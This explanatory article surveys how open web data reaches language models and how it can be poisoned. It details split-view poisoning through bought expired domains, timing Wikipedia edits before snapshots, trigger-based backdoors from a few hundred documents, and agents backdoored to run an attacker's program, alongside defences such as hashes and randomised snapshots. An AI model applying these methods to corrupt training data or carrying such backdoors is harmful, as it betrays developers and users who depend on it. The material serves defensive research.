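# How large open data collections expose AI systems to poisoning, counterfeit data, misuse and unauthorised access

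## How open and Big Data reach AI systems, and why size is a security problem

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from trillions of words, most of which developers copy from the public web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Developers therefore rely on material that strangers wrote and nobody has read in full. An attacker can exploit this by planting false or harmful content where AI systems will pick it up. The data collections also contain private records, and some hold information that helps people do serious harm.

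### Open data and Big Data

Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share with few or no restrictions. Big Data means collections too large, too varied or too fast-changing for people to check item by item. Data can be open but small, like a city's list of bus stops, or big but closed, like a phone company's call logs. In *Open data for AI* (2023), UNESCO's guidelines for governments, the researcher Soenke Ziesche observes that corporations usually collect Big Data only to raise revenue, though some have agreed to share part of it for public benefit.

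Ziesche also distinguishes technically open data, which people can download and process, from legally open data, which has a licence that lets them reuse it. A web crawl is a copy of many web pages, made by a program that follows links from one page to the next, and it can be technically open without being fully legally open. The largest open crawl comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text for training, anyone may use the archive for free for any purpose, including commercial use. Those terms do not license the pages inside it, whose copyright stays with their owners. Publishers have sent Common Crawl legal requests to opt out, and it now publishes the full list.

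Anyone can therefore read a crawl, even though it is not openly licensed. The licence matters to courts and honest developers, but it does not stop someone from planting a page or searching the archive for other people's secrets.

### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

A hobbyist who publishes a page about pruning apple trees can write what she likes, and so can her visitors if she allows comments. A crawler then copies the page without checking whether the advice is right. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the June snapshot held pages from 33.6 million registered domains and included 479 million addresses that the crawler had never visited before. Whoever controls one of those domains can change what the crawler finds there next time.

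*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine public training sets derived from this archive and states that the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also based on it. One planted page can therefore reach many developers at once.

Raw crawls are full of menus, spam and copies, so developers clean them before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI on its family of open models, describes the process. Software extracted the text from 252.6 billion web documents in 104 Common Crawl snapshots, then discarded blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact and near copies cut the pool to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion of these went into the final mix, where web pages supplied 76% of the text.

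The engineers also scored each page for quality with a classifier, a small program that sorts text by its resemblance to examples. They used mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language forum explanations as good examples, and general web text as bad ones. A false page can score well if it is clearly written, and the recipe allowed the best-scoring pages to be included up to seven times. *CORTEX* compares several pipelines and lists no check of factual accuracy for DCLM, the recipe that the Olmo team followed closely.

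Newer pipelines use stronger AI to choose which pages to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection did this for a model that anyone can download. Removing exact copies left 97 billion of the 245 billion raw pages. An AI judge then labelled several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and engineers used those labels to train a classifier that scored the rest. They compared it with two widely used open classifiers on a small set of pages picked by hand to expose mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect, the open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's scored 0.91. Reflection's classifier was much better at telling good pages from bad ones, but it does not check whether the facts on a page are correct.

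The next step is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers according to the errors. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens this way. After pretraining, the page about apple trees has a faint influence spread across billions of numbers, and the developer cannot simply delete it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, that exact removal requires retraining the model from scratch or from an earlier saved copy.

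Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Traditionally, people write ideal answers and rank the model's attempts. Those datasets are small enough for people to read, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can poison them too, since developers may recruit many contributors. At Reflection, this stage also involves too much data for people to read, as Beam produced more than 100 million practice attempts in four weeks.

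Data can reach a chatbot faster through retrieval. When a user asks about apple trees, the chatbot's software searches the web or a private document store, fetches a few pages and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. These pages skip the training pipeline, so a change the hobbyist makes to a page today can affect an answer soon afterwards. By contrast, the Common Crawl data behind Olmo 3 stopped at the end of 2024, about a year before the model's report appeared. Retrieved text has no effect once it leaves the model's input, whereas text used in training affects every later user.

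OpenAI lets site owners control the two routes separately. In robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, an owner can allow OpenAI's search crawler and refuse its training crawler. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Another program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user's request calls for them. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that this program would comply with robots.txt, as the trade site PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

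When a language model retrieves a web page, it receives the page's text through the same channel as its instructions, so it can wrongly treat sentences on the page as instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Common Crawl found such injections in a few of the 584,107 files it analysed that websites had published specifically for AI systems to read.

| Step | Who can write | Who can read | Who checks |
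|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The site's owner, and visitors if the owner lets them post | Anyone | The owner, if anyone |
| Crawling | The crawler's operator, who copies what each site supplies | Anyone, for Common Crawl; only the company, for a private crawl | Nobody, page by page |
| Extraction and filtering | The developer | The developer, and the public if the developer releases the set | Automatic rules and classifiers; people see samples |
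| Pretraining | The developer | Nobody directly, though users can sometimes draw passages out of the model | Staff, through error rates and test scores |
| Post-training | Staff, contractors and automatic systems | The developer, and the public if the developer releases the set | People for small sets, automatic graders for large ones |
| Retrieval | Whoever controls the page at that moment | The chatbot's software, and anyone else if the page is public | Search ranking, plus any filter for injected instructions |
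| Answer | The model | The user | The user |

### Integrity and confidentiality

Two standard goals of information security, integrity and confidentiality, help sort what can go wrong along these routes. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, and confidentiality means that only permitted people can read it.

Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which an attacker adds or alters data so that a system that learns from it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A developer who tests the model without the trigger won't detect the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training, and other work in which poisoned coding assistants suggested insecure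 code.

Counterfeit data, such as a fake study or news report, fits the definition less neatly. The file may reach the training set exactly as its author made it, so a check for tampering finds nothing. The collection, rather than the file, has lost its integrity because it now includes fabricated material as if it were genuine.

Confidentiality fails when third parties obtain personal or secret information, which can happen without a break-in. A web crawl can collect a password left in a public file, and a model trained on that data may later repeat it. Removing names from records gives limited protection because AI is good at matching nameless records to people. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Open-Source Datasets* discusses this risk for Americans whose data is in public collections.

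Some open data does harm even though it is accurate and lawfully public, because of what a reader does with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for data that creates risk when it spreads, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen. Harmless items can also become harmful in combination. The Georgetown essay describes a Chinese agency's database of influential people abroad, with profiles drawn from material such as blog posts, journal articles and public employment records. The essay also warns that China could exploit American intelligence systems' collection of open data by releasing fabricated datasets to mislead them. This warning is conjecture, and the essay cites no known case.

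### The argument about volume

In his guidelines for UNESCO, Ziesche mostly argues for openness, but he also briefly warns that open datasets increase the volume of data that someone can attack. The large volume also makes it less likely that anyone will identify the manipulated part.

People can inspect only a small fraction of a web crawl. Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. In the web pool behind *Olmo 3*, a page averages about 840 tokens, or some 630 words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. Reading one takes two and a half minutes at 250 words a minute. At that rate, one person would need about 93 million hours to read the whole snapshot, or 46,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Reading a new snapshot every month would take more than half a million full-time readers. These estimates are rough because the average comes from English pages that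 survived filtering, and the true figure could differ a good deal. But even at ten seconds a page, one person would need 3,000 working years to get through the snapshot.

Spot checks are likely to miss a small number of bad pages in a large collection. If *k* of *N* pages are bad, a random sample of *n* pages contains at least one of them with probability of about 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. If 1,000 of 2.2 billion pages are planted, a team that reads 10,000 at random has a 0.45% chance of seeing any of them. For an even chance, it must read about 1.5 million pages, which would take 32 working years, and it must still recognise the planted page. Software can scan every page, but it finds only what its makers designed it to detect.

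Ziesche's argument leaves open whether a larger collection also dilutes the poison. If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, they must plant more of it as each new snapshot enlarges the collection. If a fixed number of documents is enough, growth adds nothing to the attacker's work and makes the poisoned documents harder to find. Experiments are needed to settle this, and much of the security case against size depends on the answer.

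Open data also has substantial benefits. UNESCO argues that open government data lets citizens see what their governments do, and that people who reuse and combine datasets find things the original collectors missed. Open data can make AI less biased too. Translation between English and French works well because large collections exist in both languages, while speakers of many other languages have no such resource. One project has begun to fill one of these gaps with 1,200 hours of recorded Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. Ziesche adds that more diverse data will not remove bias by itself.

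Openness also lets more people look for faults. Outsiders can search a public training set for planted pages or leaked documents, which they cannot do with a secret one. Vassilev and colleagues report that few developers of large models publish key details about their data sources. The guidelines recommend a public record of which data AI systems have used and how, according to a summary by datos.gob.es (2023), the Spanish government's open-data portal.

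The argument about volume is also a weaker case against open data than it first appears, because it does not separate permission to read from permission to write. When a statistics office publishes a census table, everyone can read it, but only the office can edit it. Publication exposes the table to misuse, and someone could circulate a doctored copy, but the original is no easier to alter. A web crawl has millions of writers, and no single organisation controls what they write. A company's private store of customer messages also has many writers, although outsiders cannot read it. The risk of poisoning depends mainly on who can write to a collection, while the risk of leaks depends on who can read it. Both problems are harder to notice in a large collection, whether it is open or closed.

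## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots: how an outsider could alter a training set

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change some of the training data, and then measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a dataset that developers use. Someone who publishes a bad page has to hope that a crawler finds it and that a developer keeps it. Carlini and colleagues found ways to avoid this uncertainty, both for datasets shared as lists of web links and for scheduled copies of sites that anyone can edit. The prices and counts below come from their measurements in 2022 and 2023.

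### Lists of links and stored snapshots

Wikipedia, like Common Crawl, publishes snapshots of its content, and everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same files. Large image collections are harder to share this way. The images in LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules limit who may distribute them. LAION therefore published a list of more than five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wants the images runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

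Only LAION can change the addresses and captions on its list, but the owner of each website can change the image at the listed address. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may therefore train on different images. Nobody can alter a published Wikipedia snapshot this way, but someone who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand.

### Buying abandoned domains

Carlini and colleagues call their attack on link lists split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. They focused on expired domain names. Owners rent domain names, usually a year at a time, and some stop paying. Suppose a dataset lists a photograph on the apple grower's website, and she lets her domain lapse. Anyone can then register the name and put another image at the same address. Every later download of the dataset will pair the new image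 with her old caption. The attacker does not need to know when people will download it, because he controls the domain all year.

To find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, the team checked every domain in ten image datasets. They looked up each domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They then kept the domains that a registrar was offering for sale, left out those that speculators already held, and ranked the rest by images per dollar.

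An attacker could have spent $60 a year to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list, or of COYO-700M, a list from the company Kakao Brain. LAION-400M has 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 40,800. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in each of the ten datasets at July 2023 prices. The percentages in the fourth column are minimums, and the image counts are calculated from them.

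| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Could control for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
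| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The text of the final paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the same $1,000, which does not match its own table. Those figures appear to be left over from the first version, in which Carlini and colleagues assumed a budget of $10,000. That budget would buy 0.06% of LAION-400M, or about 245,000 images. This is only six times what $60 would buy, because an attacker would start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar.

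Older lists had decayed further, as the table shows, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day Kakao Brain released COYO-700M, 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Kakao Brain had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, long enough for some domains to lapse.

A swapped image does no harm unless somebody downloads it. To find out how often people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a talk about the work, Carlini said the team controlled 0.01% of each dataset. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

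Carlini and colleagues received about 15 million requests a month on their domains, many from unrelated crawlers. They counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. For CC-3M, 2,401 addresses requested images in a month, and 64 met both conditions. Even by this strict count, the team logged more than 800 downloads in six months that it could have poisoned.

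They also tested whether so few images could change a model. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they simulated an attack using domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. An attacker cannot edit the captions, so for each of ten object names, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that already contained the word and swapped each caption's image for the same unrelated picture. A model trained on this data to match images with text gave the picture the wrong name in 60% of cases. In a similar test, a filter for sexual images flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures they targeted.

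Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, or one image in 400,000. The $60 budget would have bought about forty times as many images, though only some would have had useful captions. The result applies to models that link images with captions. Other researchers have since tested how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a language model.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, the only clear match belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. By August 2022, 183 million of its images across 4.2 million domains had changed at least slightly since the list came out. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the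 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious, though a small attack could easily have escaped that sample.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can alter a Wikipedia article for a few minutes. Such an edit could affect many models because virtually all pretraining mixtures include Wikipedia, often with extra weight, according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Moderators usually undo vandalism quickly, so a badly timed edit will probably be gone before it reaches a training set.

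Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers developers snapshots instead. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the snapshot will contain the bad text even if a moderator repairs the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, a finance term for trading just ahead of an order known to be coming.

In 2022 the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots was easy to predict. English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress live. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. The pace hardly varied, so an article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next. By comparing earlier snapshots with the public record of edits, the team could predict an article's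 copying time to within about an hour on average.

The researchers also studied 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones lasted. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attack fails if the edit comes after the snapshot program has copied the article, or so early that a moderator reverses it before the program gets there. The researchers calculated that, with the best timing, an edit had an average chance of 6.5% across the articles of avoiding both problems. Someone who tried to alter 15 articles could therefore expect to get about one altered article into the snapshot.

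This estimate is deliberately low in some respects. Where the exact copying time was uncertain, the team assumed whatever was worse for the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. But they left out bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop anyone from attacking a large part of the encyclopaedia at once. The figure is therefore more useful as the chance of altering a chosen article than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt. The team did not test it with real edits because they considered that unethical.

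Of the 35 other language editions analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median share that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the snapshot schedule more predictable. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so a poisoned article makes up more of a model's training data.

### Checking files against their hashes

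Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as the defence against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. If someone changes a single pixel of an image, the hash comes out completely different. With a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The check works as follows:

1. The maintainer downloads an image while building the dataset and computes its hash.
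2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the image's address and caption.
3. A developer's software later downloads whatever is at that address and computes the hash again.
4. The software keeps the image if the hashes match and discards it if they differ.

An attacker who buys the domain can still put up a new picture, but it will fail the hash check. Many harmless pictures will fail too, because websites resize, crop and compress them, and each change produces a new hash even if a person would see no difference. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect for CC-3M, using the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have lost about 60% of the images still online.

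Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, avoid much of this loss. They summarise how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same hash. But they give little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker had already replaced the image by then, the maintainer will publish the hash of the poisoned version, and every developer's software will accept it. The same applies to a false picture that was on the site from the start.

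The list of hashes needs protection too. Ali (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, warns that the administrator of a central register can silently rewrite it. Ali's system records hashes on a blockchain, where other parties hold copies. It also hashes a dataset in parts, so users can tell which part has changed. Carlini and colleagues suggested public logs like those used for website security certificates. These logs would make it harder for a maintainer to give different users different lists.

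The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, who then added SHA-256 hashes to six of them: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION lists. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but few people used them. Of the six most popular download programs for each of these two datasets, only one could check the hashes. The team therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the free program behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Developers still have to choose to use the option, and many may prefer to keep the images it would reject.

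The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such protection. Their answer is convincing because the technology already existed and still went unused. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, and none of them included hashes.

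Some later projects did take up the idea. *DataComp* (2023) released CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links, and included a SHA-256 hash for each image, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". LAION (2024) reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of Carlini's study. It kept them for Re-LAION-5B, the revised list of 5.5 billion links, and also used them to remove links to illegal images. LAION describes these as MD5 hashes, an older type. An attacker can create two files with the same MD5 hash, but has no practical way to create a file that matches the hash of someone else's picture.

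People still download images from link lists. Anyone who wants CommonPool must scrape the web for it, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a recent attempt with DataComp links, in which 76.1% of the links processed passed the download stage.

Other download checks catch broken files but not substituted ones. For *Theia* (2026), researchers collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset that supplies links instead of pictures. Their software tried other links when some were dead and confirmed that each file had arrived complete, but an attacker's image would pass that check if the file was intact.

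The surest remedy is to store the images and share the copies. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, partly because outsiders can change the content behind open-web links. Its maintainers can distribute the images because they believe the images are in the public domain. LAION does not have that option for most of the web.

### Shuffling or delaying snapshots

Hashes cannot stop frontrunning, because the published snapshot already contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia instead copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when a particular article would be copied. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if copying lasts 24 hours, a bad edit would be online for about a tenth of that time and the snapshot would miss it about nine times out of ten.

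Random order would cut the risk by about two thirds, from 32% to about 10%, if the starting point is the share of reversals that took more than an hour. That is a fair starting point because an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. The 6.5% that the team calculated for an attacker who knows the schedule is a less fair comparison, because it rests on pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's chances, while the 10% is a rough average.

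Wikipedia could also copy an article, hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. It would have to ignore everyone else's changes, or an attacker could use the delay to remove good text. The team found that moderators had undone half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the copy for a day rather than five minutes would therefore leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot.

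Both methods work only if somebody notices the bad edit. An attacker could choose an article that gets little attention, or a language edition with few moderators, and make changes that look reasonable. People can also influence models through Wikipedia without breaking its rules. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how advocates' edits affected language models, although the edits were factual and had survived editorial review. A delay would not remove such edits, because they meet Wikipedia's standards.

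Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published. The foundation has since changed its snapshots, mainly to make them more reliable. In January 2026 it decided to publish a new type of export and to release snapshots once a month instead of twice (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Attackers now have fewer chances to get a bad edit into a snapshot, but an edit that gets through stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

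The new software writes its files from a stored table of revisions, which is updated from a stream of edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's engineers designed daily and monthly checks to find missing or mismatched revisions. These checks make the table more complete, but they don't remove vandalism, since a complete record includes it. The new design probably makes the 2022 method of timing edits article by article obsolete, though an attacker might still time edits for a monthly cut-off. The older system still produces a widely used file of current articles, which may remain vulnerable to the 2022 method.

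Developers can add their own delay because the new exports include each article's full history. They could use the most recent version that had stood unchanged for at least a day, but they would have to process far more text.

Common Crawl is harder to protect. A hash can show that a page has not changed since the crawl, but nobody checked the page in the first place, and no moderators would repair it during a delay. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. But this rule would also exclude accurate pages whose content appears nowhere else, such as a specialist's notes on a rare disease.

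## How few poisoned documents are enough: the 250-document experiment and a backdoored agent

An outsider who plants web pages or times Wikipedia edits well can control only a tiny part of a training set. Experiments on language models have tested whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of the data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents.

Until 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set that share at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or the length of about 2,000 novels.

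### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 72 models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing efficiently. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

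The researchers chose a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This effect can be measured straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study because it shows only once the model has learned to refuse them. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had clearly become incoherent.

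The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

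The effect of 250 poisoned documents was weakest in the smallest model. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the training runs. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last and ended with a rise of about 240, while the larger models ended between 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes are nearly the same.

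### Why the number matters more than the share

When developers scale up a model, more clean text surrounds the poisoned documents, but the larger model also learns more from each example. These two effects may roughly cancel out. The trigger probably helps the attacker too, because ordinary text almost never contains it, so billions of clean pages do little to teach the model a different response to it.

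To test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Copies trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the rate. But the attack needed more examples when many of them fell into one batch, the group of texts that the software processes before each adjustment of the model. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

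The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it obeyed harmful requests when they included a trigger. They summarised the results with the formula

*S* ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *S* is the attack's success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the attacker four more examples. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

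Percentages still matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's predictions of clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. To do the same damage to a similar model, an attacker would therefore need more poisoned text for a larger dataset.

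In some cases, clean data even strengthens a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in reply to requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can pick up habits from such data. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written in reply to other requests, the new model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others.

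Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone do not show whether the German habit belongs to the task or to the name. The clean lists settle this, because they contain the same task without the habit. They express the idea as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)),

where *L* is the share of the habit that appears with the trigger, *p* and *m* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with *p* = 5,000 and *q* = 1, *L* rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. It can never exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*p*), so the attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison. In the experiment this was about 500 examples.

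This work covers fine-tuning of small models, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining. But it exposes a weakness in checking a suspicious dataset by training a test model on it alone. A developer may see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean material.

### An agent that runs the attacker's program

A backdoored agent that issues commands on a user's computer can do far more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining data alone could make such an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, training each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. The models used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company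 Alibaba.

Post-training used only clean data and had three stages. The models learned first from examples of good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from practice on command-line tasks graded by software. This produced agents that turn a user's request into a command.

The attacker in this experiment can add documents to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the developer's methods. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so they can decide what harm to do long after training has ended.

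Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One is a string that is rare in normal text, so the attacker must put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is an ordinary string that can occur in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the poison is in the training data. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the attacker's command when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, averaged over three training runs.

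| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

To get the higher figures, the researchers had the agent respond 32 times to each of about 1,000 requests, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any response contained the command. They argue that many people use the same agent, so an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. The single-attempt rate better reflects the risk to one user making one request, which is still about one in two for the largest agent and the ordinary string.

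Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the 1.8% success rate per attempt suggests. If every request with the rare string had that same chance on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32, or about 44%, of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%. The successes were concentrated in about a tenth of the requests, for which the agent issued the command roughly one time in six.

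Unpoisoned agents never issued the command. Poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of responses to requests without the trigger, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ordinary ability.

The wording of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. The table gives results for the more effective of two styles. With the other style, the largest agent issued the command for only 3.2% of requests containing the ordinary string, even with 32 attempts at each request, and for almost none containing the rare string.

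### Comparing the two amounts

Hu and colleagues' main runs used 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of 100 billion, which is about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues had in their 250 documents. Hu's documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so an attacker would have to plant roughly 500,000 of them.

Hu's team also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 documents. Souly's 250 documents contained a similar number of tokens, 420,000. When given 32 attempts at each request containing the rare string, the largest agent issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests. It did so in 0.07% of single attempts. In five runs with only 250 of the short documents, about 50,000 tokens, no agent issued the command. The evidence therefore does not show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor of this kind.

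These low-dose results come from single runs and are erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rates in 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large agents. Even at the full dose, the rates across three runs of the medium agent with the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can work, but it does not show how many documents an attacker would need.

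### How far the results apply to the largest models

The most capable models are far larger than any in these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, and their results support this up to 4 billion parameters. Their three main models were all trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the increase in the attack's success came with model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, where a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than one with 1.5 billion.

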